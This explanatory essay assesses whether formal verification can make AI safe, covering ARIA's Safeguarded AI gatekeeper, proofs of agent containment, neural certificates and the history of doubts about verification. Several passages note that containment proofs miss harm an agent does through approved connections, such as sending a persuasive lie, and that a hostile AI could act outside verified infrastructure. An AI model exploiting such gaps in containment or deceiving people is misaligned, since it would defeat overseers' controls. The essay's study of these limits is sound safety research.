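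*Provably Safe AI* goes beyond asking for research and calls for a ban on AGI that has no provable, or at least quantitative, limit on its risks. It compares this to the rules for selling medicines. But drug companies test a medicine on samples of people and estimate its risks rather than prove that it is safe, so the comparison supports measured limits better than proofs.

### Small proofs about a modelled world

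Modest proofs about physical effects already exist for cases where someone can describe the physical world mathematically. Many use a Lyapunov function, which gives every state of a machine a number that is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. If a drone's controller always makes this number fall, the drone ends up hovering steadily. The reasoning resembles Maurer's proof that his colleague's sorting program stops, in which a whole number fell on every pass.

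Finding a Lyapunov function by hand can be very difficult, so researchers now train a second neural network to act as one. Ammann calls these networks neural certificates. AI does the hard part, finding the certificate, and a verifier only has to check it. In VNN-COMP, the two best tools settled all 80 problems about the stability of a simplified four-rotor drone moving in two dimensions, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12.

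This is a small example of the guaranteed safe AI approach, with a world model, a specification and a verifier. It also has the weakness Dickson described. To make the problem easier for the tools, its designers replaced the equations of flight with a small network trained to imitate them. The 68 proofs apply to that network, which does not model people.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

The most serious attempt to carry out the larger plan is Safeguarded AI, a programme that the British research agency ARIA started in 2024 under Dalrymple. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. The demonstration was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", which would block any action without an adequate proof.

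In a November 2025 interview, ARIA (2025) said it had cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because the programme's leaders had come to expect that ordinary AI progress would soon provide many of the abilities the phase was meant to develop. Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in May 2026 that the £18 million set aside for that phase had gone to tools for modelling and proof. She also wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

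Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where Ammann can point to an earlier success. In a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter that carries a crew. ARIA still hopes to move on to power grids, medical devices and other physical systems, but its programme ends in 2027, and Ammann says she doesn't yet know how quickly that expansion will happen.

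The leading project for guarantees about the world now works mainly on guarantees about code. This shift fits Dickson's forecast but isn't a clean test of it, because politics and the pace of AI also influenced the decision to shift. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* also supports verified software, but warns that such software is no substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

Verified code does have one direct use for AI models, which is containing agents. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight projects on proofs for widely used software and hardware, with containment as one of the goals. A proof of containment might show that an agent can never connect to a computer outside an approved list. Proving this would not require understanding the agent's neural network or modelling society. But the proof would not cover harm the agent does through approved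 connections, such as sending someone a persuasive lie.

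## Whether the past record is evidence about AI

Experts once said that formal verification could never scale, and they were wrong about much of it. Perhaps the people who now say that nobody can verify AI systems are wrong too. In steps, the argument is:

1. Researchers have refuted past claims that verification could not scale.
2. Present claims that nobody can verify AI systems resemble those past claims.
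3. Present claims therefore deserve little weight.

Omohundro, who with Tegmark proposed provably safe systems, comes close to making this argument. He has complained that formal methods have faced sceptics ever since Turing, with the 1979 paper as the worst example, and that people now underrate these methods for AI safety. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) revisited the 1979 objections when many engineers had become excited about verification. He mentions a talk by Will Wilson, of the testing company Antithesis, whose title begins "We won".

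In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson argued that people should by default be sceptical of promised safety proofs for drones or DNA synthesis machines, because no technology in use today has a proof of that kind. Omohundro granted in a comment on the essay that the low use of formal methods was some evidence of big obstacles, but he thought that both the technology and the need for it might soon change.

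The same history can support either side, depending on what one counts. People have since done things that critics of verification called impossible, but hardly any of the machines people use every day come with a proof about what they do in the world.

### What the record leaves out

The first premise is true of some claims, such as the claim that small proofs can't add up to a large one. Other claims have survived. No one can prove that a specification captures what people want, for instance, and hardly anyone reads long formal proofs, as the critics expected.

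Some apparent refutations also address a different claim from the one the critics made. Donaldson (2010), a verification researcher, first read the 1979 paper after Vardi had called it misguided, and thought it was wonderful. He agreed that some of its arguments no longer applied, but only because "the goals of formal verification have changed". His explanation fits Microsoft's driver checker, which looks for broken rules and doesn't prove that a driver does its job. It doesn't fit seL4 or CompCert, whose developers proved their software correct against the kind of full specification the critics had in mind.

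Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, calls those three projects "islands of success" in a field that otherwise had very little practical impact. When he was a doctoral student, another student told him that "nobody is ever going to use this stuff", and a colleague at Oxford later advised him to change fields if he wanted to have impact. His most sustained attempt to prove them wrong was GPUVerify, a tool that checks programs for graphics processors for data races, in which two threads use the same memory in no fixed order and at least one of them changes it. His team chose a narrow property in a niche area so that the tool could be highly automatic. From around 2014 he turned to fuzzing, which found bugs in industrial software with millions of lines of code. The doubters around him were mostly right about the twelve years he had spent mainly on formal methods.

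Choosing a suitable target is still part of the method. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report that Google DeepMind's agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections in the messaging service Signal, down to the machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives a total of about 6.5 million lines and explains that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of Signal's library. The result is impressive, and the software matters to many people, but someone who knows only that "Signal has been verified" will overestimate what the next project is likely to achieve.

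The way people score predictions also favours the optimists. Since time can't confirm a "never", a list of such predictions will contain only failed and open ones, unless a theorem has proved some of them right. A prediction that something will happen "one day" can come true, but no amount of waiting can prove it wrong.

The verdict on the critics also depends on when it is made. Most accounts of the early doubts about model checking come from its founders, after the method had succeeded. But a 2002 column in Communications of the ACM gave a very different account of the 1979 dispute, describing academics who had urged program proofs on practitioners with a "total disinterest" in them. Eight years later, Vardi judged that the critics had been misguided, and by 2019 Lipton was asking, "Did we miss the point years ago?" Jane Street's *Formal methods and the future of programming* appeared in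 June 2026, after one of the trading firm's staff had spent 25 years telling people that the firm was not interested in formal methods. An assessment made in 2002 would have been much more favorable to the critics than one made now, and the current assessment may also change.

Supporters of verification have made failed forecasts too, including Dijkstra's of almost bug-free programs and Hoare's of a verifying compiler. In a more recent forecast that is still open, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems* that building AGI that provably meets human requirements would "soon be technically feasible", with the help of mechanistic interpretability and AI that writes proofs. Three years later, AI writes proofs very well, but interpretability has led to proofs only about tiny networks.

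In his exchange with Dickson, Omohundro also relayed a narrower forecast from several experts, who expected systems based on language models to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. This came true well ahead of time. He added that such systems would "open the floodgates" to applications in safety and elsewhere, which has begun to happen for ordinary software but not for trained networks.

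### How much a doubt is worth by itself

Suppose that experts consider 200 verification projects, of which 100 are feasible and 100 are not. The experts are a gloomy group. They doubt 90% of the feasible projects and 95% of the infeasible ones. These figures are invented, but they show how the reasoning works:

| | Experts doubt it | Experts don't doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible projects | 90 | 10 |
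| Infeasible projects | 95 | 5 |

Before anyone asks the experts, a given project has a 50% chance of being infeasible. If the experts doubt it, it is one of the 185 projects they doubt, of which 95 are infeasible, so the chance rises to 95/185, or about 51%. Their doubt is almost no evidence of infeasibility because they doubt nearly every project. If they had doubted only 30 of the feasible projects instead of 90, the chance would have risen to 95/125, or 76%.

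Suppose experts doubted 90 projects that somebody later completed, and were right to doubt 95 others. A historian would probably find the 90 but miss the 95, because few people write about systems that nobody managed to verify, and the experts' record would look terrible. Judging how reliable the doubters were requires both numbers, and nobody has both for formal verification.

In the same example, dismissing the experts' doubt only moves the estimate from 51% back to 50%, which is still no reason to expect success. Widespread pessimism about verifying AI is therefore very weak evidence either way, and a forecast has to depend on the pessimists' reasons.

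The historical record is more useful for testing the reasons behind these predictions, because some of them come up again. *The Verification Gap*, for example, cites Rice's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem as evidence that "universal verification of general-purpose AI safety" is impossible. The claim is true, but Rice's theorem applies equally to compilers, and people have still verified one.

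*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes a more careful argument of this type. It defines a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, and as AGI if it always matches or exceeds human ability. Trust means assuming that the system is safe. Under these definitions, no safe and trusted system can be AGI. The proofs draw on Turing's work on the halting problem, and a variant of the program D that defeats any halting checker illustrates the idea:

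1. D asks the AI system whether D will eventually stop.
2. If the system answers "yes", D runs forever.
3. If the system gives any other answer, including "I don't know", D stops.

Both "yes" and "no" would be false, so a safe system has to answer "I don't know", and D then stops. A person who trusts the system can work this out and so correctly say something about D that the system can't.

The reasoning is sound, but the system fails only on a puzzle designed around its own answers. The paper acknowledges that real systems could use more practical definitions of safety and trust.

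### Which remedies carry over to AI

Other doubts about AI depend more on engineering than on theorems. For these, it helps to ask what resolved the corresponding doubts about programs and whether the same remedies are available now.

| Past argument | What answered it | Trained networks | Code around them | Effects in the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can believe an unread proof | A small kernel that checks every step | Partly: most network verifiers produce no proof for a kernel to check | Yes | Yes for the proof, no for the model of the world it relies on |
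| Small proofs don't add up to large ones | Parts with precise interfaces | Only in tiny networks, where researchers found structure after training | Yes, if the parts are separate enough | Rarely, since harm can come from the way harmless parts interact |
| Proofs are too long and nobody can automate them | Solvers, and later language models | Partly: tools settle narrow questions about small and medium-sized networks | Yes, for a growing range of programs | Only after someone has described the relevant part of the world mathematically |
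| The specification misses the real need | Narrow properties and testing, which help but don't solve the problem | For the stability of an answer, but not for its helpfulness | Often, as with "never crashes" | For simple limits such as an approved list, but not for "does no harm" |
| There are too many states | Abstraction, compact descriptions of sets of states, and bounded search | Partly: calculating with ranges is a form of abstraction, but the ranges become too wide in large networks | Yes, for many designs and some programs | Only for simple models, such as a drone that moves in two dimensions |

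The second premise of the argument from the record is therefore mostly true of code, partly true of trained networks, and mostly false of effects in the world.

The kernel is the easiest remedy to transfer, because it can check a formal proof on any subject. *Was software just always too complex for humans?* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes an extreme case, the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof took 17 million lines of AI-assisted code, and the Lean community has certified it even though nobody yet understands how it works. If someone could produce a formal proof about a language model, it could be just as trustworthy.

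However, the kernel doesn't check everything that has to be right. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author fuzzed a verified version of the compression software zlib and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which compiled Lean programs depend on but the proof did not cover. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues more generally that AI has changed the cost of producing proofs but "has not, by itself, changed the cost of trusting them".

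Doubts about using AI to verify ordinary code have quickly become outdated. In December 2025, *VeruSAGE-Bench* reported that models such as Claude Opus 4.5 could prove most individual functions in its tests. There was no evidence that they could break a whole project's goal into specifications for its parts. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) cited a test in which GPT-4 proved only 20% of a sample of seL4's theorems, although nearly 40% needed just one line of proof. In April 2026, *PROMISE* noted that reported success rates for mid-level lemmas on projects like seL4 were often below 30%, and described existing methods as still far from scaling to large verifications.

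Six months later, Anthropic and Theorem published their proofs about 123 libraries. The proofs don't strictly refute the earlier results, because GPT-4 was already an old model and proving that code won't crash is a different task from proving seL4's lemmas. But anyone who had treated those percentages as a lasting limit would have been badly misled.

Program size may still be an obstacle. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, from April 2026, recommends verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as the safer investment and calls projects of over a million lines a high-risk bet. Donaldson is optimistic about two other traditional obstacles, the shortage of experts and the work of repairing proofs when code changes. He had never used Lean before AI helped him complete a sizeable proof in it. He also thinks the 1979 argument about modified programs will be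 much weaker if AI can keep proofs in step with code.

He and his colleagues are now applying these methods to the software that runs language models for customers, in a project called Keystone that ARIA funds. This software has an unusually clear specification, because a transformer's next word fragment is a mathematical function of its parameters and the preceding text. The software takes many shortcuts to save time, such as reusing earlier calculations when two requests begin with the same text. The team wants to prove that these shortcuts don't change the result. Mistakes in the software could also expose one customer's data to another, since many customers share the same processors.

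Keystone shows how close verified code can come to a trained network without establishing whether the network is safe. The specification is the network itself, so if the network's parameters lead to instructions for making a poison, correct software will deliver exactly those instructions.

Remedies for state explosion are harder to transfer to neural networks, because they rely on regularities in the system. Donaldson's example is symmetry. If ten identical components are all connected to one another, a model checker can treat up to 3,628,800 arrangements of them as one. If they are connected in a ring, it can combine only about ten. Engineers often build regular systems on purpose, but training a network doesn't guarantee any regularity that a verifier can use. Better AI doesn't remove the problem either, because, as Donaldson notes, even a clever language model can't make a system's state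 space smaller.

A program's effects on the world are hard to specify even when the relevant part of the world is all software. One reader who replied to Omohundro in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* strongly supported code that comes with proofs, and thought people could prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But proving that a program never triggers an unknown bug in some database server on the internet, through a series of innocent-looking requests, would require a description of every system the program might contact and every way it could go wrong. The reader thought the same task would be far harder in biology.

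In the same discussion, Omohundro said he wanted to verify the infrastructure that an AI might attack, for example by proving that a database server has no bug that would let the attack succeed. This replaces a question about effects in the world with one about code, for which remedies exist. Another reader objected that a hostile AI could act outside the protected infrastructure, so verifying it would be "a partial solution at best".

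### Thirty years from the paper to the kernel

Proving that something once thought impossible can be done doesn't show that the next, harder thing is possible, or when it will be. People who have learned to discount pessimism can overlook this and assume that each refuted doubt means more success will follow. The seL4 proof showed that a microkernel could be verified, but Heiser, who had helped write that kernel, still thought that verifying a larger one was out of the question.

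Timing matters much more for AI than it did for kernels. The seL4 proof came thirty years after the 1979 paper, but the delay did not make the task much harder, because designers keep microkernels small on purpose. Researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks around 2017, so a similar delay would last until about 2047. But it took only seven years to get from GPT-2, released in 2019, to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Clarke told Communications of the ACM that people who work on model checking are "always behind" because new systems keep getting more complex. If the same happens with AI, researchers could refute today's doubts about the models of 2026 long after people have stopped using those models.

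AI-written proofs change this comparison, though not for every part of the work. According to SiliconANGLE, mathematicians had expected the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take "several years". Claude took 11 days, which is about 100 times as fast if "several" means three. At the same rate, thirty years of work would take less than four months.

But for most of those thirty years, the methods and tools needed to write the seL4 proof did not exist or were not good enough. The proof itself took about 20 person-years of work. AI may speed up research on methods and tools as well as proof writing. Donaldson expects language models to make it easy to try out new verification algorithms and, increasingly, to prove that they are sound.

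AI is less certain to speed up deciding what to prove and modelling the world. If writing proofs is half the work of a project and becomes 100 times as fast, the project still takes just over half as long as before. Specifying a proof that a program won't crash takes little time, so writing the proof faster saves most of the time. But writing the proof may be a small part of the work of proving that an AI system won't help to start an epidemic. The rest includes biological experiments, which faster proof writing doesn't shorten, and arguments about which risks are acceptable.

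Progress in AI also produces new systems that need verifying, so verification may not catch up even if proofs get faster. Omohundro, one of the most confident supporters of provable safety, expected much more powerful adversaries and much better mathematical AI to arrive within the same decade. He thought replacing today's technology with provably safe versions would be very challenging, and that the transition "may involve great hardship and loss of life".
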